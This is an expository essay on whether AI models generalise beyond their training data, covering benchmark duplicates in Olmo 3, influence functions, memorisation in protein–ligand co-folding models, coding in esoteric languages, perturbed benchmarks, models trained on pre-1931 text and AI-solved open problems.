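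Many test questions are therefore much less new than they look. But a duplicate in the training data doesn't guarantee success. In the researchers' own tests, Olmo 3 solved only 46% of the MBPP exercises, although every exercise had a duplicate. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so a higher success rate on problems with duplicates wouldn't prove that the duplicates had helped.

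### What training on duplicates changes

To measure the effect directly, Spiesberger and colleagues split three tests in half and fine-tuned 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 models on duplicates of one half. The tests were MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR, which asks questions about stories such as murder mysteries. Some models trained on exact copies and others on artificial semantic duplicates. A third group trained instead on the items in Olmo 3's training data that were closest to the test in embedding space but weren't duplicates.

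The researchers then tested each model on both halves and on a related test: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. The table shows one version of the semantic duplicates for each test.

| Test | Fine-tuning data | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
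| MuSR | semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MuSR | close non-duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| ZebraLogic | none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | semantic duplicates | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic | close non-duplicates | – | 22.9% | – |
| MBPP | none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
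| MBPP | semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP | close non-duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

On MuSR, accuracy on the half without duplicates rose by up to 22 percentage points, as much as on the other half. The model seems to have learned something that helps with MuSR stories in general, since a model that answered by blending its closest training examples should have gained more on the stories it had trained on. What it learned may be a way of reasoning or only a way of setting out answers, because the fine-tuning data included worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5.

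Training on exact copies of half the MBPP exercises raised accuracy by 17 points on that half and by only 2 on the other, which looks like memorisation. Training on semantic duplicates of the same exercises raised accuracy by similar amounts on both halves.

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that reach new items in the same test but not related tests. Their evidence that the gains are shallow is weaker than their evidence that the model generalised. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval is the best match of the three, since it asks for short Python programs, as MBPP does. Semantic duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on HumanEval by almost 12 points, more than on MBPP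 itself.

A further experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. If 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items are duplicates of a given MBPP exercise, the exercise has about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items. The researchers therefore fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, these models were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the other half of MuSR than models trained only on ordinary examples.

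Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the comparison model's score fell from 57% to 51% between the fifth and tenth passes. The rate was also less natural than it sounds, because it came from MBPP. The search had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, yet MuSR stories made up 5% of the fine-tuning examples. The experiment shows that a few hundred duplicates can noticeably raise a test score, but it doesn't show how much duplicates have raised the scores of existing models.

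### Close in embedding space but no help

Training on close items that weren't duplicates produced no clear gain on any of the three tests. On ZebraLogic it lowered accuracy by 14 points, perhaps because most of the close items were much easier puzzles of the same kind. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the gains come from duplication rather than similarity of topic.

The MuSR comparison is weak support for this because even the closest items in Olmo 3's data had a similarity of only about 0.4 out of 1. In the programming tests, most pairs above 0.8 were duplicates, while almost none of those at the low end of the range the researchers checked were. MBPP provides the fairest comparison because it has many close neighbours. Training on the neighbours that weren't duplicates raised accuracy by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

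This complicates the claim that success depends on distance to the training data. Two programs that handle lists may have similar embeddings even though one doesn't help in writing the other. A supporter of the interpolation account could reply that the relevant distance is between solutions. But a semantic duplicate is an item whose solution is enough to solve the test item, so a model that has learned that solution will succeed almost by definition, and the composition account predicts this too.

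### Which documents influence an answer

A search for neighbours can't tell which of them a model relied on. Influence functions address this by estimating how much more likely a model would be to give a certain answer if one training document had counted slightly more. For an answer *q* and a document *d*,

influence ≈ ∇log *p*(*q*) · *H*⁻¹∇log *p*(*d*),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to a text and *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. Apart from *H*, this is the same kind of product of gradients (∇) as in Domingos's kernel argument.

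In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two language models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and to 2.5 billion tokens of their pretraining data. For factual questions, the most influential documents mostly differed from question to question and often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, the same documents tended to influence many problems of the same type, and the answers usually didn't appear in them. Many of these documents demonstrated a method, for example with a formula or code.

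This is good evidence that the models did not look up the answers to the mathematical problems. The sample was a small part of the pretraining data, so documents containing those answers may have been elsewhere, but it did contain the answers to many of the factual questions. The evidence against blending is weaker, because a model that blends would also use worked examples of the same type of problem. Ruis and colleagues also estimated each document's influence without retraining the models to check those estimates.

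*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained language models on abstract, structured data before training them on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The early stage improved what the models learned later. This benefit can't come from blending similar content, because the abstract data had no subject matter in common with the later texts. But the experiment doesn't trace individual answers to their sources, so it supports the value of learning procedures more than it supports any explanation of a particular answer.

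### Protein models and the Runs N' Poses test

Some of the most detailed comparisons of a model's success with its inputs' similarity to the training data come from models that predict how small molecules bind to proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A small molecule that binds to it, such as a drug, is called a ligand. The ligand usually sits in a hollow called a pocket, and its position and shape there are called its pose. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the folded protein and the ligand's pose together. These models contain transformer layers, but they learn from three-dimensional structures instead of ordinary text, so findings about them may not apply to language models.

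Protein structure models such as AlphaFold 3 get most of their training data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records each structure's release date. Researchers can therefore test a model on structures released after its training ended and search the earlier ones for close matches. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix. Its test set, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 complexes (proteins with their ligands).

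They scored the similarity between a test complex and a training complex as

similarity = 100 × pocket coverage × pose overlap,

where pocket coverage is the share of the pocket that the two have in common, and pose overlap measures how well the ligands match in shape, position and chemical features. If the pockets match by 80% and the poses by 50%, the similarity is 40. A prediction counted as correct if the ligand was within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position, as a kind of average over its atoms, and its contacts with the protein were accurate.

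All four models did better on complexes that resembled their training data. IPT's *Co-Folding Models*, a trade article, reports that success falls nearly linearly as resemblance decreases, reaching about 20% for the least familiar poses. *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) gives exact figures for the complexes with a similarity between 0 and 20, and also tests the same models on FoldBench, a more general collection.

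| Model | FoldBench, protein–ligand | Runs N' Poses, similarity 0–20 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61.2% | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| Protenix | 62.7% | 21.1% |

The low-similarity group contains only 90 ligands, of which AlphaFold 3 got 26 right and Protenix got 19. The difference between the models could be chance, but the fall from over 60% is far too large to be. Low-similarity complexes are also rare. In the version of the test set described by Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, 76 of 2,073 complexes are in the lowest similarity band and 477 are in the highest, from 80 to 100. An average over newly released structures therefore mostly reflects structures similar to the training data.

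More training data hasn't clearly helped with unfamiliar complexes. Boltz-2 trained on almost two more years of structures than Boltz-1, but Škrinjar and colleagues found no clear improvement on complexes with the same level of similarity to the training data. The extra structures mainly made the test complexes more similar to the training data. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* reports a similar pattern for peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Boltz-2 was the most accurate of three co-folding models on complexes that overlapped with its training data, but the accuracy of all three fell substantially, to similar levels, on complexes that didn't.

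Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that these models largely memorise poses. To test how well copying would work, they took the most similar training complex for each test complex and laid the new ligand over the old one, adjusting it slightly to avoid collisions. At high similarity, this method placed the ligand within 2 ångströms almost as often as AlphaFold 3 did. It did much worse when the contacts with the protein also had to be accurate. They also needed the correct pose to choose the best training complex, and AlphaFold 3 doesn't have that information. Copying would therefore be enough to produce many of AlphaFold 3's correct poses, but the comparison doesn't show that AlphaFold 3 produces them by copying.

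The similarity score depends on the correct pose. A complex counts as familiar when its correct pose resembles one in the training data, which is different from having a familiar protein sequence and ligand formula. This makes the score good at detecting reuse of old poses, but nobody can calculate it before knowing the correct pose.

Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, found a way to predict a model's accuracy without knowing the correct structure. They measured how closely 25 predictions by the same model agreed with one another. Given one complex that a model got right and one that it got wrong, this measure ranked the right one higher about 87% of the time. It outperformed the Runs N' Poses similarity for all seven models they examined. Nearness to the training data therefore isn't the best available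 predictor of success, although the predictions could agree partly because the model memorised the pose.

### Familiar proteins or familiar ligands

In *MIRAGE*, Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) mainly studied a different task, predicting how strongly a ligand binds to a protein. They grouped proteins into families with similar sequences and counted each family's structures in PDBbind, a public collection, up to 2019. They then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured binding strength, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

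For the model Nesso-1, the correlation rose from about 0.1 for the least-studied families to about 0.5 for those with the most structures. The chemical similarity between a test ligand and known ligands made no such difference. As a control, the researchers trained a collection of decision trees without any data from the family being tested, and its accuracy didn't rise with the size of the family. In families with five or fewer structures, the control had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.32 for Nesso-1.

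Recognising a protein's family can raise scores considerably in such tests. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues trained another simple model on the proteins without any information about the ligands. It reached a correlation of about 0.64 when they split the complexes at random, but only 0.25 to 0.33 when they kept whole families out of training. A model can therefore score well on a random split by learning which proteins tend to bind strongly, without learning how a particular ligand fits.

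Škrinjar and colleagues point to a different cause of failure. In their test, even complexes with a similarity between 30 and 40 were close to the training data in other ways. On average, their proteins shared over 60% of their sequence with the closest training complex, and their pockets matched by over 80%. The models usually found the right pocket, and the researchers think the main difficulty was an unfamiliar pose in a familiar pocket. The two results are compatible because binding strength and pose are different tasks, and similar chemical formulas don't guarantee similar poses. Together, the results show that "near the training data" can mean quite different things for the same kind of model.

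A study of a single viral protein also suggests that a ligand's chemical similarity to the training data matters little when the protein is familiar. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3 on unpublished structures of 489 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein in the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, compared with 40% for a conventional docking program, which searches for a good fit in a fixed protein structure. AlphaFold 3's accuracy did not correlate meaningfully with a ligand's similarity to those released before the model's training ended.

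Kim and colleagues see this as evidence that AlphaFold 3 can handle ligands unlike those in its training data. That is fair, but up to 326 of their earlier ligands for the same protein were public by the models' training cutoff, so the pocket was probably well represented in their training data. AlphaFold 3 also rarely predicted unusual shapes of the protein. It correctly predicted 4 of the 19 cases in which part of the chain was twisted and none of the 20 in which a loop had swung open.

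In some results, AlphaFold 3 was less accurate on proteins more similar to its training data. Prat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SIGMADOCK*, compared their own docking model with AlphaFold 3's published results on PoseBusters, a set of 308 complexes. AlphaFold 3 scored 87% on proteins whose sequences were less than 30% similar to its training data, 82% on those between 30% and 95% similar, and 78% on those at least 95% similar. Prat and colleagues call this decline unexpected, since their own model became more accurate as similarity rose.

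The least similar group had only 38 complexes, so a difference of nine points could well be due to chance. The three figures average 80%, but AlphaFold 3's published overall score was 84%, and Prat and colleagues couldn't explain the mismatch. A protein with an unfamiliar sequence can also hold a ligand in a familiar pose, and Škrinjar and colleagues report that 87% of PoseBusters complexes have a pose-and-pocket similarity above 50. The figures are therefore a good reason to distrust sequence similarity as a measure of novelty, but only weak evidence that AlphaFold 3 does well far from its training data.

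### Whether unfamiliar complexes are harder

Unlike most other comparisons of this kind, the protein studies check how hard the test cases are by using a program that doesn't learn from similar examples. Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional docking program the correct shape of each protein and the location of its pocket. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity to the co-folding models' training data, so the unfamiliar ligands weren't unusually hard to fit into their pockets.

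But the docking program started with the protein's correct shape, which a co-folding model has to predict. When the researchers used AlphaFold 3's predicted shapes instead, docking also became less successful at low similarity. Part of the difficulty may therefore be predicting how an unfamiliar pocket changes shape around its ligand, which docking into the correct shape doesn't test.

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues got a different result when they compared 50 proteins that have no known relatives in PDBbind with 50 from large families. Smina, a conventional docking program that hadn't learned from either group, succeeded on 86% of the proteins from large families and 62% of those without known relatives. The proteins without known relatives were apparently harder regardless of a model's training data. The researchers acknowledge that in their study of binding strength they can't separate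 memorisation from other difficulties that happen to accompany small families.

### Changing the input to a finished model

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the input while keeping the same protein and ligand. Kim and colleagues describe work in which researchers altered a protein's sequence so that bulky amino acids filled the pocket. The ligand could no longer fit, but co-folding models still placed it there with high confidence. As in Gray's experiment with hidden patterns, an answer based on the closest training example would be wrong, and here the models gave that answer.

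This is strong evidence that the models can place a ligand in a familiar pose even when that makes atoms collide. It is less clear what they should have done instead, because they always have to put the ligand somewhere, and their training structures show only ligands that bind. A model could have learned a good deal about how ligands bind without learning anything about when they fail to.

Extra information in the input can also compensate for a model's unfamiliarity with a protein. Co-folding models usually receive a list of related sequences from other organisms. Amino acids that tend to change together across these sequences are probably in contact. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues ran Boltz-2 with and without this list.

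| Input to Boltz-2 | Unfamiliar proteins | Familiar proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Single sequence | 2% | 66% |
| With related sequences | 46% | 66% |

The weights and training data were the same in both rows, so most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar proteins came from missing information in the input. For familiar proteins, Boltz-2 had apparently already learned the information in the list. For unfamiliar ones, it could use the list to predict structures that it otherwise couldn't, which is hard to explain by retrieval alone.

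Proteins that switch between two very different folds may mark a limit to this ability. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reviews tests in which versions of AlphaFold had to predict the less common fold. They succeeded for 35% of 92 proteins whose second fold was in the training data, but for only one of seven whose second fold wasn't. Seven proteins are too few to prove a difference, because a true success rate of 35% would still produce one success or none about 23% of the time.

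Retraining provides better evidence. Researchers trained CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2, without the alternative shapes of its proteins. It still predicted 57% of those shapes correctly, mostly ones that differed slightly or moderately from the shapes it had trained on. But according to Lee and Porter, it consistently failed on fold-switching proteins, whose sequence can take two completely different folds.

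Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, examined the full range of shapes that Boltz-2 can produce. Boltz-2 turns random noise into a structure in many small steps. Hasyim repeatedly went back to an earlier step, changed the remaining noise slightly and let the model finish again, while steering the search towards rare shapes and correcting for that steering afterwards. This allowed Hasyim to estimate the probability that Boltz-2 assigns to shapes it would almost never produce in ordinary use.

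The model's shapes changed in physically reasonable ways, but it gave too much weight to shapes close to the crystal structures it had trained on. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has both learned some physics and memorised structures. For one protein, EF-Tu, the search found a compact, a half-open and an open shape. Only the half-open one was far from the training data, so the model can't simply have copied it. But if that shape lies between the other two, as its name suggests, the model could have produced it by blending them rather than by using learned physics.

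## Tests in unfamiliar programming languages and on models of historical text

Researchers searched Olmo 3's training data for near matches to test questions, but outsiders cannot do this when a company keeps its data private. Researchers can instead choose tests that the data are very unlikely to have covered. For example, they can ask a model to solve a familiar problem with a simple program in a language that very few people use. Or they can train a model only on text written before the answer existed.

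### Familiar problems in rare languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests five models on 80 programming problems in five esoteric languages, which people invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. The problems range from adding two numbers to standard textbook algorithms. The models received the documentation for each language and had to solve each problem by writing a program that passed six tests. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. The table shows the highest score any model reached in each esoteric language with any of five prompting methods. The repository counts come from the code-sharing site GitHub, where Python has 684,596 repositories.

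| Language | What a program consists of | Repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | eight one-character commands that change numbers in a row of cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | commands laid out on a two-dimensional grid | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | functions applied to other functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | dialogue in the form of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

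No model solved any problem beyond the 20 easiest. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average, and allowing eight attempts instead of one helped little. GPT-5.4 got the highest score, 11.2%, at its highest reasoning setting, with up to five rounds to see what its program did and revise the code.

Sharma and Chopra think the main cause is that these languages are rare in training data. They point out that GPT-5.4 made different kinds of mistakes in the rarer languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it usually wrote valid code, but the code often did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, 70–100% of its programs were invalid and never ran.

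But these languages are also much harder to write than Python. A Brainfuck program has no variables and receives the digit 5 as the character code 53. To add two numbers of any length, it has to convert each digit, keep track of carries and signs, and print the answer one character at a time. Python does all this in one line. Sharma and Chopra reply that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and open research problems, so difficulty alone can't explain such low scores. This comparison is weak because many people who can prove a difficult theorem would make mistakes in thousands of characters of Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a causal test would need an invented language of matched complexity, with some models seeing more of it in training than others.

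### The same problems with tools

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to six coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. The study left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. The agents could test their code any number of times, keep useful files from one problem to the next, and submit up to three answers per problem.

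| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest setting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% |

Both studies tested GPT-5.4. Its score rose from 0% to 100% in Whitespace and from 6.2% to 98.8% in Brainfuck, so the earlier scores were not a limit on what it could do in rare languages.

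The new scores also weaken the argument from rarity. The six agents averaged only 35% in Brainfuck, by far the most common of the four languages, but 84% in Whitespace and 48% in Shakespeare, the rarest. Four languages are too few to measure the effect of rarity, but among languages this uncommon, how hard a language is to write apparently matters more than its rarity.

The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly, a technique called metaprogramming, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, but its 1,884-character handwritten program for adding two whole numbers failed. The model then wrote a Python library that kept track of the memory cells and stored each number as a list of decimal digits. The library produced a 24,500-character program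 that passed all six tests, and Opus 4.6 kept using the library for later problems.

To find out how much this technique mattered, Sharma and colleagues told both agents to write the code directly, without access to the command line. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 dropped from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. Some of the drop may have come from losing other uses of the command line, such as running scripts to check results. Even so, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems directly, compared with at most 5 in the first study.

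### Advice and working code

Sharma and colleagues then tried to teach the technique to three weaker agents. In some runs, the agents received written advice, such as treating Python as a compiler (a program that translates code into another language) and fixing the Python rather than the Brainfuck. In others, they received the advice and a small library of helper code, but no solutions. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

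| Agent | Language | Neither | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice did almost nothing, while the library helped two of the agents greatly. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these two mainly lacked the ability to build the necessary code, not the idea of building it. This explanation fits the Brainfuck results, where the library contained functions for moving, copying and printing numbers. It fits the Befunge-98 results less well, because that library was only a simulator for checking programs, and the agents could already run theirs. The simulator may have helped because its code shows in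 Python what each Befunge command does.

### What the detour through Python supports

These results fit both accounts. A supporter of the interpolation account can argue that the strongest agents succeeded by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, since their training data contain an enormous amount of Python. Programmers have also published compilers that produce Brainfuck, so the agents may have seen the technique. JavaScript worked nearly as well as Python for both agents, and so did Rust for GPT-5.4, but both languages are also common.

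The agents' preference for Python is weak evidence that they depend on familiarity, because even a person who knew Brainfuck perfectly would probably use Python to avoid keeping track of 24,500 characters by hand.

The programs are good evidence for the composition account. A Brainfuck program usually breaks if one character is wrong, so blending existing programs would rarely produce one that works. Opus 4.6 wrote functions for small operations, combined them into arithmetic routines, and used those in new problems. In a separate recorded run, it planned to use methods from earlier problems to find the least common multiple of two numbers, by dividing one number by their greatest common divisor and multiplying the result by the other.

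So the agents seem to have relied heavily on familiar parts but not on close examples of the finished program. This is compatible with the distance claim and supports the weaker version of the composition account. It doesn't show that models ordinarily work this way, because the agents had a precise description of each language and could test every guess. Haiku 4.5's scores also show that familiar parts aren't enough for every model.

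### Altered benchmark questions

An older way to make a problem less familiar is to change the details of a published test question. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic, and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. In a related test, adding one irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. Many people took these results as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

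The evidence from changed names and numbers was weaker than it seemed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. Their result doesn't prove the other 12 were unaffected, since a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach significance with only 100 original problems.

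Newer models lose less accuracy. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, tested 14 models on *GSM-Symbolic* and found an average drop of 2.4 percentage points, and 1.3 for GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. They also rewrote the stories more thoroughly while keeping the numbers and the answer. The average drop was 4.0 points for rewrites of the original problems and 8.3 for rewrites of problems that already had new names and numbers. Accuracy was generally higher on versions worded more like the original.

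The rewritten problems were often harder as well, which weakens this result as support for the distance claim. Singh and colleagues had used three other models to identify and filter out many of the easy ones. Some rewrites also added a step, for example by giving a shopper's change as 1% of $1,100 instead of $11.

Other results in the study are clearer signs of memorisation. When a rewrite accidentally changed a problem's numbers, models sometimes still gave the answer to the original problem. Rewriting also lowered accuracy by about 5% on a test from 2022, but not on one from November 2025, which the models had much less chance to memorise.

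Other recent results vary with how the input is changed. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), distracting text made performance collapse in GPT-4o mini but not in the newer o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) reordered the answer options in 360 multiple-choice questions. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, while GPT-6 Luna Pro's fell from 81.7% to 79.4%, differences of only six and eight questions.

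Models can still struggle with individual hard problems. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes an olympiad problem on which GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% after rewording. The organisers chose this problem as an example of a failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

### A model that learned from text before 1931

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and the same amount of training computation.

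One test measured whether models of historical text like talkie could learn Python, which didn't exist until decades after 1930, from a few examples in the prompt. A problem counted as solved if at least one of a model's 100 attempts was correct. The historical models solved far fewer problems than modern models of the same design, but they improved slowly and steadily as training computation increased.

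Every correct program from the historical models was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and Talkie had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie solved this by copying the line that shifts the letters and changing "+ 5" to "- 5".

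Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, because people were using such ciphers long before 1931, and talkie could have combined information about decoding from its training text with the unfamiliar notation in the example. Copying the example unchanged would have failed, but a model that copies with occasional random changes might also swap a plus for a minus once in 100 attempts. The result would be more convincing if talkie changed the sign often, made few other changes, and kept the plus when the problem asked for a second function that encodes.

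Some later text also got into the training data. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights could give facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-weight version can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in when a document is misdated or an old book has a modern introduction. These leaks don't show that the training data included any Python, and talkie's poor results suggest that the data contained little or none. But the leaks mean that an answer from after the cutoff may still have been in the training data.

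### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of this kind, in which a model trained only on knowledge up to 1911 would have to discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The science writer Philip Ball discussed the proposal in *Nature* in 2026.

Success would be very strong evidence against the interpolation account, provided no later text had leaked into the training data, because nothing written before 1911 comes close to the finished theory of general relativity. It would fit the composition account well, since Einstein built on existing parts, including special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces. Failure would be much weaker evidence, because almost every physicist in 1911 would have failed too, and Einstein himself took years and made several mistakes along the way.

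Leaks would matter more here than in the Python test, because a single misdated physics book could contain the answer. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) checked for leaks by measuring the probability that models assigned to short descriptions of historical events. Historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoff, while the probabilities from a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed little with the date of the event. This suggests that the training data as a whole is mostly free of leaks, but the test wouldn't detect a single misdated book.

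Their own model, TypewriterLM, stops at 1913, so researchers could run a version of the test on it. It would almost certainly fail, for reasons that have little to do with transformers. Its training text is all in English, whereas Einstein published his work on relativity mostly in German. Most of the text dates from the nineteenth century, and a collection of Royal Society scientific papers makes up only 0.13% of the training text. The model may therefore never have learned some of the parts it would need, in which case the composition account predicts failure too.

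Small models have already been given easier versions of this test. GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion weights and was trained on text written before 1900, was asked to explain physics experiments. But whoever picks the experiments already knows which ones led to new physics. Choosing them and describing them clearly can give the model much of the answer, and a vague response can look like a discovery to someone who knows the theory. A fair test would mix these experiments with others that led nowhere, and would require the model to correctly predict a result that the older physics gets wrong.

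### What small historical models can show

Luo and colleagues compared several historical models with two modern ones on standard tests. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. Random guessing scores about 25% on both.

| Model | Training text | Weights | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 32.3% |
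| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| Talkie-1930 | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Talkie scores only slightly higher than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many weights. Talkie's failure to write long programs is therefore weak evidence of a limit on transformers in general, just as GPT-2's failure would be. Some questions also assume knowledge from after 1930. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their comparison, the gap between talkie and its modern counterpart shrank by about half.

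The quality of the text explains part of the remaining gap. Software that reads scanned pages makes many mistakes, especially with old print. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on text from ordinary scans gave only 30% of the performance of training on text transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

The modern twin shows how much the choice of training text matters for a model of this design and amount of computation. It doesn't show why, because the two sets of text differ in quality and subject as well as date, and the web contains plenty of Python. A third model trained on clean modern text with all the programs removed would help explain the difference. If it learned Python from examples much better than talkie did, missing code couldn't be the main reason for talkie's poor results.

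A success in these tests is therefore more informative than a failure. If talkie really worked out how to reverse the cipher, a transformer can do that in a notation it has never seen. Its failure to write a ten-line program may be due to its size, the scanning errors or the lack of code, and a larger model might succeed.

Larger historical models would make failures more informative. Talkie was the largest that Levine and colleagues knew of in April 2026. They planned to release a model that summer at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They also estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. TypewriterLM, released in June, is smaller than talkie. *Chronologic* (2026), a September benchmark of how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-weight talkie as its historical model. The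 chat version of talkie scored 22.6 on the benchmark's knowledge questions, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2.

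## What solved open problems and new games show

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Nobody had published the answers, so the systems can't simply have repeated them. The proposed 1911 test is also meant to rule out repetition, but these results already exist.

A new theorem can have a familiar proof. For example, if changing one line of a proof about even numbers proves the same statement for odd numbers, the second proof is new but very close to the first. So to judge the interpolation account, we need to know how close each proof's method was to earlier work. The best guide is the judgment of experts who have studied the proofs.

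One false step invalidates a proof, just as one wrong character breaks a Brainfuck program. The developers also published versions of the proofs that a computer can check step by step, mostly in the language Lean.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition. Trying every choice for *n* variables takes 2^*n* attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* above zero.

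OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows only as *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The exponent per variable falls towards zero very slowly. Ignoring the log log factor, halving it requires raising *n* to the fourth power. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm for this refutation on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input.

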